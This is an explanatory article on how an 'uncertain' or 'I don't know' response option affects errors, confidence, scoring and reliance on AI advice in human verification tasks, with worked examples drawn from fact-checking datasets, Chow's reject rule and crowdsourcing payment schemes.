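# The "uncertain" option in human verification tasks: its effect on errors, confidence and reliance on AI advice

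## What does an "uncertain" option add to a true-or-false check?

In a verification task, a person judges whether a given claim, match or answer is correct. Fact-checkers do this with news stories, firearms examiners with pairs of cartridge cases, and users of AI systems with the answers they receive. Under forced choice, the person must choose one of two verdicts, such as "true" or "false". An uncertain option adds a third response, worded "uncertain", "unsure", "cannot tell" or "don't know", which commits the person to neither verdict.

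Suppose two checkers assess the claim "Shakira is Canadian" after reading the same sentence about her: "Shakira is a Colombian singer, songwriter, dancer, and record producer". Both know that a person can hold two citizenships, and each puts the chance that the claim is false at about 85%. The first checker works under forced choice, so he must answer "true" or "false", and he answers "false". The second can also answer "uncertain", and does. Their recorded answers differ although their beliefs are the same. Someone who later reads the first checker's "false" can't distinguish it from the "false" of a person who had looked up the citizenship records. The second checker's "uncertain" shows the doubt, but not that he thought the claim was probably false.

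### What the third response can mean

The second checker's "uncertain" could mean at least three things. It may describe the evidence, if the sentence does not give any checker enough information to tell whether Shakira is Canadian. It may describe the checker, who cannot tell but might be able to with more time or knowledge. Or the checker may have a view but prefer not to commit to it, because the reward for being right does not outweigh the risk of being wrong.

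The Shakira claim comes from FEVER, a dataset for developing fact-checking software, whose third label is an example of the first meaning. For *FEVER* (2018), Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues had 50 annotators produce 185,445 short claims and check them against the introductory sections of Wikipedia pages. Annotators labelled each claim Supported, Refuted or NotEnoughInfo, and about a quarter of the claims were labelled NotEnoughInfo. That label was for claims that no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute. "Shakira is Canadian" was to be labelled NotEnoughInfo unless annotators found something more explicit, such as a statement that Canada had denied her citizenship. An annotator can therefore be quite sure that NotEnoughInfo is the correct label, and can be right or wrong about it, as with any other label. The labels also apply only relative to a source. Thorne and colleagues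 avoided the words "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is not the only source worth consulting.

Even in FEVER, "Not enough information" could mean that an annotator had not found evidence, rather than that there was none. The guidelines told annotators to press "Skip" and choose this label if they reached the end of a page without finding evidence, and advised them to spend no more than two or three minutes on a claim. Expert annotators checked a 1% sample against the whole of Wikipedia, with no suggested time limit, and their results showed that the regular annotators had found 72.36% of the relevant sentences. The missing sentences probably did little harm to the labels. Many were redundant (for "Akshay Kumar is an actor" an expert added 34, most of them film listings), and the researchers found only 4 wrong labels among 227 examples that they checked themselves.

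Whether evidence is enough for a verdict depends partly on a dataset's rules. *FEVEROUS* (2021), a later dataset, dropped FEVER's rule that annotators need explicit evidence to refute a claim, so the Shakira claim might well be labelled as refuted there. *HoVer* (2020) includes a harder case, the claim that Christian Bale starred in a 2010 movie by an American director. The evidence is that the English director Christopher Nolan made a film with a 2010 date. The two seem to conflict, but Bale could have starred in another film that year, so the correct label is NotEnoughInfo. Annotators often miss such possibilities. When a further annotator labelled 100 of the dataset's claims, only 63% of the labels matched the majority's.

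In *AmbiFC* (2021), annotators compared claims with sections of Wikipedia pages, and most of their disagreements were between "neutral" and one of the other two labels. They split between "supported" and "neutral" on 20,366 section tasks and between "refuted" and "neutral" on 10,778, but between "supported" and "refuted" on only 6,248. "Neutral" was also the most common label, at around 60% of sections, which partly explains why most disagreements involved it.

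People who agree that the evidence is insufficient may still disagree about why. In *Evidence Absence Is Not Evidence Insufficiency* (2026), two annotators gave the same main label to 94.4% of 250 items. Both chose "not enough information" for 215 items, but they agreed on the type of insufficiency for only 54.9% of those.

"Uncertain" answers cannot be scored when the same label covers all three meanings. Suppose a checker judges 100 claims, gets 60 right and 15 wrong, and marks 25 "uncertain". If those 25 answers correctly report that the evidence does not settle the claim, the checker has given 85 right answers. If they mean only that the checker could not tell, the figure is 60. An analyst cannot tell from the label alone which figure is correct, and "inconclusive" findings in forensic firearms comparison present the same problem. The analyst also cannot tell whether more information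 would help. It can resolve an annotator's ignorance, as *Annotation Uncertainty in the Context of Grammatical Change* (2021) points out, but it cannot remove an ambiguity in the item itself.

Experiments with open answers have the same problem. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, asked participants six hard questions about visual details in films. They counted "I don't know", blanks and random typing as suspended judgement, and hedged guesses such as "green?" as answers. The two coders agreed almost completely, so the count is reliable, but it does not separate participants who could not remember from those who did not try.

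A researcher can avoid the problem by asking about the evidence and the annotator's own doubt separately. The annotation guide in *VeriTrail* (2025), a study of how to detect unsupported statements in AI output, has the labels "Insufficient evidence" and "Conflicting evidence" for the evidence, and a separate "Uncertain" flag for the annotator's doubt. Someone who leans towards "supported" but wonders whether the evidence is strong enough chooses "supported" and sets the flag. This answer records both which way they lean and that they have doubts, which the two Shakira checkers could not do. *AVeriTeC* (2023), a set of 4,568 real-world claims, also has a separate label for conflicting evidence, which includes claims that are technically true but mislead by leaving out context.

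### How to measure the effect

The invented example of the checker with 100 claims also illustrates the basic measures. Suppose the same person, if forced to answer true or false, would have guessed on the 25 doubtful claims and got 10 right.

| | Forced choice | With an uncertain option |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 70 | 60 |
| Wrong verdicts | 30 | 15 |
| "Uncertain" | 0 | 25 |
| Suspension rate | 0% | 25% |
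| Accuracy among answers given | 70% | 80% |
| Correct share of all items | 70% | 60% |

The suspension rate is the share of all items on which a person gives no verdict. Accuracy among answers given is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of verdicts, here 60 out of 75, or 80%. The correct share of all items is the number of correct verdicts divided by the number of items, here 60 out of 100, or 60%. Both measures were 70% without the "uncertain" option, so a reported change in "accuracy" is hard to interpret without knowing which measure was used.

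Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, draw the same distinction for memory. Their example is a witness who correctly names three of the five people at an event, and so recalls 60% of them with 100% accuracy. If the witness also named someone who was not there, accuracy would fall to 75%, but the share recalled would stay at 60%. When people must answer every question, as in a forced-choice test, the two measures are always equal.

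Two further measures concern confidence. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. If a well-calibrated person is 80% confident in each of 50 answers, 40 are correct. Discrimination, which Koriat and Goldsmith call resolution, is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Someone who gives every answer a 50% chance and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated but has no discrimination. Someone who is 40% confident in every wrong answer and 41% confident in every right one discriminates perfectly but is badly calibrated. Discrimination matters more for the uncertain option because it determines which answers a person holds back. Without it, a checker who marks a quarter of the items "uncertain" can expect to lose a quarter of the right verdicts along with a quarter of the wrong ones.

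When an AI system offers a verdict first, reliance means following its advice, and over-reliance means following it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) adopts a definition of appropriate reliance that requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right on 75 of every 100 trials. Participants rejected its advice on 30.5, of which 20.8 were trials where it was right and 9.7 where it was wrong. They therefore followed 15.3 of the 25 wrong recommendations, an over-reliance rate of about 61%. They responded appropriately, by following right advice or rejecting wrong advice, on 63.9 trials in 100. Neither measure is much use alone, because a participant who followed all the advice without reading it would have responded appropriately on 75 trials in 100 but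 had an over-reliance rate of 100%.

Other studies count only the cases in which the person first gave a different answer from the AI. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) takes the cases among these where the AI was wrong, and defines over-reliance as the share in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The restriction makes sense because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, nobody can tell whether the advice had any influence when the person and the AI already agreed. That paper sets out four possible outcomes, each starting from a first answer that is either right or wrong, so an "uncertain" option does not fit the scheme. A person who starts at "uncertain" and then adopts a wrong AI verdict has relied on the AI, but the case matches none of the four outcomes. A person who answers "uncertain" after seeing wrong advice has avoided the error without giving the right answer, and the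 researcher has to decide whether that counts as rejecting the advice.

### Better verdicts and better self-knowledge

An "uncertain" option might improve the recorded verdicts, people's sense of what they know, or both. These are separate claims, but evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for the other.

Suppose the checker in the table is 80% confident on 75 of the claims and gets 60 of them right, and is 60% confident on the 25 doubtful ones and gets 10 right. Under forced choice, average confidence is 75% and accuracy is 70%, so the checker is mildly overconfident. With the uncertain option, the analyst excludes the 25 doubtful claims, and confidence and accuracy on the rest are both 80%. The checker's self-assessment has not changed, but calibration now looks perfect because the calculation leaves out the claims on which that self-assessment was worst.

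The true-or-false verdicts that people do give may still be more useful than before, since fewer of them are wrong. That could be enough for an editor who publishes only those verdicts, but someone who trains fact-checkers also wants people to get better at recognising the limits of their knowledge. An "uncertain" option could conceivably help with this by making people stop and ask whether they know the answer. To find out, a researcher has to collect confidence ratings on every item, including those marked "uncertain", or give everyone the same later test.

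### Varying the option and merely including it

In the table, 10 of the 25 "uncertain" responses would have been right under forced choice. This is the most important fact about those responses, but real data from the three-response format don't include it. A researcher can estimate it by randomly giving some participants two response options and others three, then comparing the groups. If everyone has the "uncertain" option, the study shows how often people use it but not how it affects their verdicts.

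The five experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues, with 3,132 participants in total, belong to the second type. They randomly assigned access to AI advice and let everyone decline to answer. In the first experiment, people without AI advice suspended judgement on 36% of the questions. This design can show how AI access changes that rate, but not how many right and wrong answers those people would have given if they had been required to answer.

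Sometimes a study offers an uncertain option but discourages its use. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had online raters judge the factual accuracy of sentences written by Google's Gemini models. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess" or skip the question, but the researchers asked them to try to avoid both, and scored "Can't confidently assess" as incorrect. Their reported average human accuracy of 75.1% is therefore closer to the share of all items judged correctly than to the share of definite answers that were correct. They also counted the labels "Unsupported" and "Disputed" as "Inaccurate", so they treated judgments about the evidence as judgments that the claim was false. These choices suit a study of AI assistance, but we can learn very little from its results about what an uncertain option does.

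Koriat and Goldsmith's 1996 article summarises three earlier experiments in which they varied whether people could withhold answers. Memory researchers had found that people seemed more accurate when they recalled things freely than when they picked answers from a list, although they remembered more with the list. But free recall usually lets people leave things out, and tests with a list usually require an answer to every question, so the comparison changed two things at once. Koriat and Goldsmith added the missing combinations, free recall with compulsory answers and a list test with permission to skip. When both groups could withhold answers, their accuracy was virtually identical, so the apparent advantage of recall had come entirely from the freedom not to answer.

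## When is "uncertain" the best answer?

The freedom not to answer is worth using only if wrong answers have a cost. Suppose a checker gains 1 point for a right verdict, loses c points for a wrong one and gets 0 for "uncertain". If the verdict has probability p of being right, its expected payoff, meaning the average over many such verdicts, is

p − c(1 − p).

The checker should give the verdict if this is more than 0, which is the case when

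p > c / (1 + c).

The right-hand side is the break-even confidence, the probability of being right at which a verdict and "uncertain" have the same expected payoff. If a wrong verdict loses 3 points, the break-even confidence is 3/4, or 75%. The two checkers who are 85% sure that "Shakira is Canadian" is false should both answer "false", which has an expected payoff of 0.85 − 3 × 0.15 = 0.40 points. If a wrong verdict loses 9 points, the break-even confidence rises to 90%. Answering "false" would then lose half a point on average, so both should answer "uncertain".

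When c is 1, the break-even confidence is 50%. In a true-or-false task, the likelier verdict always has at least a 50% chance of being right, so choosing "uncertain" never gives a better average score than answering. A checker who is 51% sure gains 0.02 points on average by answering, and one who is exactly 50% sure neither gains nor loses. An experiment on AI advice that pays ten cents for a right answer and deducts ten for a wrong one has the same break-even confidence. "Uncertain" can still be the better choice there if the questions are open-ended, because a person's best guess may have less than a 50% chance of being right.

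"Uncertain" can also be the best answer when there are more than two verdicts, because even the most likely one may have a probability below 50%. For example, a person may give "supported" a probability of 45%, "refuted" 30% and "not enough information" 25%. Choosing "supported" then loses 0.10 points on average at c = 1, so "uncertain" is better.

"Uncertain" can also be the best answer when one kind of error is worse than the other. Suppose an editor earns 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for "uncertain", but loses 3 for passing a false claim as true and 1 for rejecting a true one. Answering "true" is then worthwhile only if the claim is more than 75% likely to be true, and answering "false" only if it is less than 50% likely to be true. At 60%, "true" loses 0.6 points on average and "false" loses 0.2, so "uncertain" is the best answer.

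A break-even confidence of t requires a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes this formula for tests of AI systems, with the threshold stated in each question's instructions. It also points out that a threshold of 0 is ordinary right-or-wrong grading, under which the best policy is always to guess. Jain and colleagues scored their raters' accuracy this way, counting "Can't confidently assess" as incorrect.

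Adding the same amount to all three payoffs, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the best answer. Payoffs of +1 for a right verdict, −3 for a wrong one and 0 for "uncertain" are therefore equivalent to payoffs of 1, 0 and 0.75. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) uses both wordings in its tests of language models. The second version deducts nothing, so it is useful when researchers cannot take money away from participants.

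### Chow's rule

The rule comes from work on machines that read printed characters. When poor printing or electrical noise makes a character hard to identify, the machine can either guess or reject the character and leave it for someone else. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings, and derived the system with the lowest expected loss. Chow also considered minimizing the error rate for a given rejection rate, which needs no weights.

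In its usual modern form, Chow's rule sets the penalty for a correct answer at 0, for an error at 1 and for a rejection at d, a value between 0 and 1. The machine should reject an item if the probability of its most likely answer is 1 − d or less. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule for any number of possible answers and lets the penalty for rejection differ from item to item.

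This is the break-even formula in different units. "Uncertain" scores 1 point less than a right verdict, and a wrong verdict scores 1 + c less. Dividing both differences by 1 + c gives an error a cost of 1 and a rejection a cost of 1/(1 + c). The threshold is 1 minus the rejection cost, or c/(1 + c), so a rejection cost of 0.2 corresponds to a penalty of 4 points and a threshold of 80%. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that the rejection cost should be below 0.5, because choosing at random between two answers has an average cost of 0.5. For the checker, this again means that c must be greater than 1.

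Chow's rule assumes that the probabilities are correct. Hendrickx and colleagues explain that it is inappropriate when a system has only estimated them from data. People also have to estimate how likely they are to be right. Suppose a correct verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3 and "uncertain" scores 0. A checker feels 80% sure of claims on which he is right only 70% of the time. He gives a verdict because 80% is above the break-even confidence of 75%, and he loses an average of 0.2 points per claim.

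His estimates do not have to be exact, however. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. Errors of judgement matter only when they put an item on the wrong side of the threshold. Whether people follow the rule depends on how they decide that they cannot tell.

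### A hundred claims

Suppose another checker has 100 claims to judge. She has a 95% chance of being right on 40 of them, 75% on another 40 and 55% on the last 20. Under forced choice she can expect 38 + 30 + 11 = 79 right verdicts and 21 wrong ones. The table shows how her results change if she marks some claims "uncertain", with her total score under three penalties.

| Claims marked "uncertain" | Right | Wrong | Accuracy among answers given | Score, c = 1 | Score, c = 3 | Score, c = 4 |
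|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79 | 21 | 79% | 58 | 16 | −5 |
| The 20 at 55% | 68 | 12 | 85% | 56 | 32 | 20 |
| The 60 at 55% or 75% | 38 | 2 | 95% | 36 | 32 | 30 |
| 20 at random | 63.2 | 16.8 | 79% | 46.4 | 12.8 | −4 |

Marking the 20 most doubtful claims "uncertain" removes 9 wrong verdicts and 11 right ones. At c = 1 this lowers her score from 58 to 56, even though accuracy among the answers she gives rises from 79% to 85%. At c = 3, where each wrong verdict loses 3 points, it doubles her score from 16 to 32. Marking these claims "uncertain" raises her score when c exceeds 11/9, or about 1.22, the penalty at which the break-even confidence is 55%.

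When c is 3, the break-even confidence is 75%, so answering the 40 claims at that level makes no difference to her score. It makes a large difference to someone who uses her verdicts. If she answers them, that person gets 80 verdicts with 12 errors, and if she doesn't, 40 with 2. At c = 4 she should hold back all 60.

*On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), the other paper behind Chow's rule, presents a general relation between errors and rejections that lets us calculate the error rate from how the rejection rate changes with the threshold. When the threshold passes 55%, our checker withholds 20 verdicts with a 45% chance of error each, so she can expect 9 fewer errors. When it passes 75%, she withholds 40 more with a 25% chance of error each, and can expect 10 fewer. If her probabilities are correct, she can work this out without checking the individual verdicts.

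Now suppose she marks 20 claims "uncertain" at random. She can expect 4.2 fewer wrong verdicts and 15.8 fewer right ones, so accuracy among the answers she gives stays at 79%. At c = 4 her expected score still rises slightly, from −5 to −4, because her average verdict loses points and she gives fewer of them. A drop in errors or a better score therefore isn't enough to show that she held back the right claims.

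A more direct test compares the error rate among the withheld items with the rate among all items, a measure that Hendrickx and colleagues call rejection quality. These rates are 45% and 21% when the checker withholds the 20 most doubtful claims, but both are 21% when she withholds the random 20. People who withhold very few items tend to score better on this measure, as their survey also notes. If our checker marks 60 claims "uncertain", the error rate among them is only about 32%, even though marking those 60 is her best choice at c = 4.

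Hendrickx and colleagues also describe a combined measure that counts an item as a success if the system accepts a right answer or rejects a wrong one. Our checker has 79 successes under forced choice and 77 if she withholds the 20 most doubtful verdicts. Each total is 21 higher than her score at c = 1, because she makes 21 errors under forced choice. The combined measure is therefore equivalent to scoring with a penalty of 1, and on a true-or-false task it cannot favour withholding verdicts that are more likely to be right than wrong. Both measures also require the analyst to know what the withheld answers would have been.

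### "Double or nothing"

Crowd workers, who label images or transcribe recordings online, earn a small payment for each task they complete. They usually have no reason to admit doubt, so they answer whether they know or not. In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) designed a payment scheme that makes it worthwhile for workers to choose "I'm not sure" when their confidence is below a certain level.

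The requester, who sets the task, chooses a confidence threshold T. Workers should skip a question if their confidence in their best answer is below T, and otherwise give that answer. The requester mixes in gold-standard questions, whose answers he already knows, without telling workers which they are. Only the gold questions determine the payment, but workers have to treat every question as if it might count.

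The payment starts at a small amount. Each right answer to a gold question multiplies it by 1/T, each skipped gold question leaves it unchanged, and a single wrong answer reduces it to the minimum, which is usually zero. In Shah and Zhou's example, T is 1/2, there are three gold questions and the maximum is 80 cents. The payment must start at 10 cents, because each right answer doubles it, to 20, 40 and then 80.

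Suppose a worker has 10 cents and is 60% sure of the next gold answer. Skipping leaves 10 cents, while answering gives a 60% chance of 20 cents and a 40% chance of nothing, or 12 cents on average. At 40% confidence the average would be 8 cents, so skipping would be better. In general, answering multiplies the expected payment by p/T, so it is better than skipping only if p is greater than T. The amount already earned doesn't affect this comparison. The other questions don't either, as long as the worker's chances of being right on them are independent.

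In a yes-or-no task, though, T = 1/2 has the same defect as c = 1. Workers always have at least a 50% chance of being right with their best answer, so they never gain by skipping. A worker who is 95%, 75% and 55% sure of the three gold answers can expect about 31 cents for answering all three, against 28.5 cents for skipping the last. With T = 3/4 and the same maximum, the starting amount is 33.75 cents and each right answer multiplies it by 4/3. The worker can still expect about 31 cents for answering everything, but almost 43 cents for skipping the last question. Shah and Zhou used T = 0.75 when they simulated questions with two answers.

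A requester could also set the same threshold by adding payments instead of multiplying them. For each gold question, a worker would then earn an equal share of the maximum payment for a right answer, a fraction T of that share for a skip, and nothing for a wrong answer. The two schemes differ in what they pay people who contribute little.

| Result on the three gold questions | Double or nothing | Adding up |
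|---|---|---|
| Three right | 80 cents | 80 cents |
| Two right, one skipped | 40 cents | 66.7 cents |
| Three skipped | 10 cents | 40 cents |
| Two right, one wrong | 0 cents | 53.3 cents |
| One wrong, two skipped | 0 cents | 26.7 cents |

Someone who answers yes-or-no questions at random has a one-in-eight chance of getting all three gold questions right. Double or nothing pays that person 10 cents on average, and adding up pays 40. Each additional gold question halves the average payment under double or nothing but doesn't change it under adding up. Shah and Zhou prove that no other payment rule with the right incentives gives less to random guessers.

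They derive the scheme from a condition that looks much milder, which they call "no free lunch". A worker who answers at least one gold question, and gets all the ones they answer wrong, must receive the minimum payment. The condition does not cover a worker with two right answers and one wrong. Yet according to their uniqueness theorem, double or nothing is the only payment scheme that satisfies it and gives workers the right incentives at threshold T.

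The proof starts from a worker who is exactly T sure of an answer and must be indifferent between giving it and skipping. The payment for skipping must then equal T times the payment for being right plus 1 − T times the payment for being wrong, whatever happens on the other questions. With three gold questions and a minimum payment of zero, the no-free-lunch condition requires one wrong answer and two skips to pay nothing. If one of those skips is replaced with an answer, the weighted average of the payments for being right and wrong must be zero, and since neither can be negative, both are zero. The same argument for the remaining skip shows that every result with a wrong answer pays nothing. If no answer is wrong, the payment for skipping is therefore T times the payment for being right, so each right answer multiplies the payment by 1/T. The maximum of 80 cents fixes the starting amount.

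A worker who skips every question still earns 10 cents, and Shah and Zhou show that the requester cannot avoid some such payment. A worker whose confidence is below the threshold on every question should skip them all. If doing so earned only the minimum, the worker would have a reason to guess instead, since guessing could not earn less and might earn more.

The mechanism is designed for workers who want the highest expected payment, although it exposes them to a lot of risk. At T = 1/2, for example, a worker who values money by its square root would need to be about 71% sure before answering. Shah and Zhou reply that crowd workers do many small tasks a day, so their hourly earnings soon approach the average. They also extend the theory to workers who value money differently.

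Another extension lets workers choose between confidence levels such as "moderately sure" and "absolutely sure". A wrong answer at the highest level still reduces the payment to the minimum, but a wrong answer at a lower level doesn't have to. The requester then learns which answer an unsure worker thinks is more likely.

Shah and Zhou tested the payments on nine tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for such work, with 35 workers for each version of each task. One version required an answer to every question and paid a fixed amount for each right one. Another offered an "I'm not sure" option and used double-or-nothing payment. The error rate among attempted questions was much lower in the second version, at a similar total cost. Skipping at random would not have lowered it, so workers either skipped questions they were more likely to get wrong or took more care over the rest. The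 experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, because it varied the option and the payment together.

Fewer errors among the answers given would be of little use if workers gave too few answers. Shah and Zhou therefore combined the answers of 3 to 11 workers by majority vote in the five multiple-choice tasks. The final labels usually had fewer errors in the version with the option, often by half or more. This is better evidence of a practical benefit, since every question counts towards the result. It doesn't show that workers applied the threshold T, and Shah and Zhou did not expect moderate changes in the amounts to alter the results much.

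### Penalties in examinations

Examiners have long deducted marks for wrong answers, a practice known as formula scoring. The usual deduction on a question with k options is 1/(k − 1) of a mark, which gives a break-even confidence of 1/k. The deduction is therefore one mark on a true-or-false question and a third of a mark on a question with four options. A student who guesses blindly among four options gains one mark a quarter of the time and loses a third of a mark otherwise, averaging zero.

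If a four-option question earns one mark for a correct answer and loses a third of a mark for a wrong one, the penalty removes the average benefit of random guessing but is too small to make students withhold doubtful answers. A student who rules out one option and guesses among the other three gains about 0.11 marks on average. An examiner would have to deduct three marks for an error to make students leave out true-or-false answers when they are less than 75% confident.

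Budescu and Bar-Hillel concluded in 1993 that a rational candidate never gains by leaving out an answer under the usual penalty. *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way* (Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo, 2013) tested this conclusion. In the first experiment, 24 students took three tests of 26 true-or-false questions. They placed each answer under "Go for points", which scored +1 if correct and −1 if wrong, or under "Guess", which scored 0. Students answered every question, even when they chose "Guess", so the researchers could calculate what the withheld answers would have scored.

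After each test, the researchers used the student's results to estimate how many answers the student should have withheld. The student then moved answers between the two columns to match that number, without changing any of the answers. The average score was then 0.48 of the maximum, compared with 0.45 if every answer had counted. In a second experiment, with 48 students and questions that offered two named alternatives, the corresponding scores were 0.61 and 0.58.

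Withholding answers seems to have raised scores at c = 1, which should be impossible under the formula. The answers left under "Guess" in the second experiment were right only 41% of the time, so each would have lost 0.18 points on average. A student who had known this would have done better still by switching to the other alternative, which was right 59% of the time. The formula assumes that people know their chances and choose the likelier answer, but the students did not do so on these questions.

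The gain may also partly reflect hindsight, because in the second experiment the researchers used the same test to calculate the best number of answers to withhold, which was only about two out of 20. In a third experiment, with four options per question, some students applied the number from their first test to their second. Their scores did not differ significantly from what they would have been if every answer had counted. Arnold and colleagues attributed this to the smaller penalty of 0.33, but the number may have been less useful on a new set of questions.

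## How do people decide that they cannot tell?

A checker has to estimate the chance that her verdict is right and then decide whether that chance is high enough. Koriat and Goldsmith treat these as separate steps in their 1996 model. A person first searches memory for possible answers, then judges how likely the best candidate is to be right, a step called monitoring. In the last step, control, the person compares this confidence with a criterion, the lowest confidence at which he or she is willing to answer, and withholds the answer if confidence falls below it.

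People can therefore misuse an uncertain option because their monitoring is poor or because their criterion is wrong. Suppose the break-even confidence is 75% and two checkers are each right only 60% of the time. The first feels 90% sure of his verdicts, so his monitoring is poor, though his criterion may be sensible. The second knows that her chances are about 60% and answers anyway, so her criterion is too low. A reminder of the penalty might help her but would do little for him.

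The criterion should rise with the penalty for errors, and Koriat and Goldsmith found some evidence that it does. In their comparison, which Ackerman (2026) summarises in *It's Time to Opt Out*, people gained 1 point for a right answer and lost either 1 or 10 for a wrong one. They withheld 39% of their answers under the smaller penalty and 45% under the larger. The highest confidence at which they still withheld an answer rose too. The share of withheld answers rose by only six percentage points while the break-even confidence rose from 50% to about 91%, possibly because people were either almost certain or almost clueless about most questions, so few of their answers fell between those two levels. Everyone could withhold answers, so the comparison shows the effect of the penalty but not the effect of being able to withhold.

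### Control sensitivity

Control sensitivity measures how closely a person's decisions to give or withhold answers follow their confidence in those answers. Researchers usually calculate it as a gamma correlation. They pair every answer the person gave with every answer the person withheld, count the pairs in which the given answer had the higher confidence, subtract the pairs in which the withheld answer did, and divide by the total of the two counts.

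Suppose a checker gives three verdicts, at 90%, 80% and 60% confidence, and withholds two, at 70% and 30%. Pairing each verdict she gave with each one she withheld makes six pairs. The verdict she gave had the higher confidence in five pairs and the lower in one, so her control sensitivity is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. If she had given the verdict at 70% and withheld the one at 60%, it would have been 1.

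A score of 1 does not mean that the decisions were good. A checker scores 1 if he withholds every verdict below a fixed level of confidence, whether that level is 30% or 95%, and even if his confidence is unrelated to whether he is right.

In Ackerman's experiments, average control sensitivity was between 0.85 and 0.94 whenever people could answer "I don't know" or skip a question, so they evidently applied their criterion quite consistently. When people use an uncertain option badly, the cause is more likely to be a criterion set too high or too low, or confidence that does not match their accuracy.

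### When people stop thinking

Koriat and Goldsmith's model does not cover how long people think about a problem. People are usually less confident in the answers that took them longest. An older account, in which people think until they reach a fixed level of confidence, such as 80%, cannot explain this. It also implies that someone who could not reach that level would go on thinking forever.

In 2014, Ackerman proposed two rules for when people stop thinking about a question. The confidence they require before submitting an answer falls as time passes, and they will spend only a limited amount of time. Her 2026 article adds a third rule for tasks in which people may opt out, for example by answering "I don't know". They opt out if their confidence is below a certain level, however long they have been thinking.

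Suppose someone needs to be 90% confident to submit an answer after five seconds, but only 60% confident after thirty. She opts out if her confidence is below 35%, and she never spends more than forty seconds. If she is 95% sure after five seconds, she submits immediately. If she is 50% sure, she keeps thinking, and after forty seconds she submits her best answer even if she is no surer. If she is only 20% sure, she opts out, however long she has spent.

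Ackerman tested the model in three experiments with 596 participants in total. In the first two, people chose one of four words to complete a verbal analogy, such as "Chick–Hen is like Calf–?". They then rated their confidence in the answer and decided whether to submit it or opt out. Because they had to answer first, Ackerman knew which of the withheld answers were right. In a pilot study with 126 people, having to answer first made no significant difference to how often people opted out. A submitted answer gained 2 points if right and lost 2 if wrong, and opting out scored 0, so the break-even confidence was 50%.

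The first experiment had 42 students, who played for imaginary points, and 151 online participants, who earned a penny per point. One online group could answer "I don't know", another could click "Better skip it", and a third had to submit every answer. Ackerman found no significant difference between the two wordings, although she had expected people to skip more readily than admit ignorance.

In the second experiment, all 191 participants could answer "I don't know", and Ackerman randomly assigned them to three groups with different incentives. The first group had the same payoffs as before. The second could earn part of its bonus by submitting more than four right answers a minute. The third started with the full bonus of 60 pence, lost 4 pence for each wrong answer it submitted and gained nothing for right ones.

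The third experiment was a new analysis of earlier data from 212 people, who answered general-knowledge questions such as "In what year did the French Revolution start?" by giving a range of a fixed width. They were randomly assigned to four groups. One group could answer "I don't know", one could ask for help, one could do either, and one could do neither. A correct answer again earned 2 points and an incorrect one lost 2, while people who asked for help lost 1 point. They later saw the question again, along with a more knowledgeable participant's answer.

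| Experiment and group | Answers withheld | Average confidence in withheld answers | Withheld answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: students, "I don't know" | 13% | 30% | 30% |
| 1: online, "I don't know" | 13% | 39% | 34% |
| 1: online, "Better skip it" | 15% | 37% | 37% |
| 2: standard payoffs | 12% | 43% | 48% |
| 2: bonus for speed | 12% | 44% | 38% |
| 2: losses only | 23% | 47% | 41% |
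| 3: "I don't know" | 41% | 30% | 27% |
| 3: "Get help" | 17% | 34% | 35% |
| 3: both options | 39% | 33% | 25% |

The share of answers that people withheld ranged from 12% to 41%, but their average confidence in those answers varied much less. Ackerman concludes that people opt out when their confidence falls below a stable level. They would then withhold more answers when questions are harder, which would explain why they withheld so many on the general-knowledge questions. People without the option answered only 46% of those correctly, compared with 66% of the analogies.

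However, the averages do not show the criterion. Someone who withholds every answer below 50% confidence might be 35% sure of those answers on average. The figures in the table are therefore compatible with the break-even confidence of 50%, and they may change little even when the criterion does. Suppose the losses-only group withheld the same 12 answers in 100 as the standard group, at an average confidence of 43%, and then 11 more at an average of 55%. Its overall average would rise only to about 49%. The actual average was 47%, not significantly different from the other groups, so the group may well have raised its criterion.

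The confidence scale also seems to matter. In the first and third experiments, it ran from 0 to 100%, and the averages were between 30% and 39%. In the second, it ran from 25% to 100%, and the averages were between 43% and 47%. The higher minimum may explain some of this difference, since an answer that someone would have rated at 10% had to be rated at least 25% on the second scale. Ackerman leaves open whether the difference means anything more.

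There is better evidence that the criterion does not change as people think. In every group, confidence in withheld answers was unrelated to the time spent on them, whereas people were clearly less confident in the analogies they submitted slowly. Few individuals showed a significant relationship between time and confidence in the answers they withheld. A typical participant withheld only about four analogies, too few to reveal much, but people with the "I don't know" option withheld about 13 general-knowledge answers each. Of the 52 who withheld more than two, only three showed a significant relationship.

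It is less clear why people wait before opting out. In the first experiment, online participants spent an average of 17 seconds on an analogy before answering "I don't know", and 12 seconds before submitting a solution. In her 2014 study, Ackerman asked people to rate their confidence every 15 seconds. When their confidence in an answer they later submitted started very low, it stayed low but didn't fall further. If the same is true of withheld answers, people were already below their criterion at the start and could have opted out at once.

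A 1981 finding may explain part of the delay. Glucksberg and McCloskey concluded that people say "don't know" quickly when a first search of memory finds nothing relevant. If they do find relevant facts, they examine them in detail and say "don't know" only if the facts don't give an answer. An analogy shows people all the relevant words, so they always have something to examine. On the general-knowledge questions, people took 17 seconds to say "I don't know" and 20 seconds to submit an answer.

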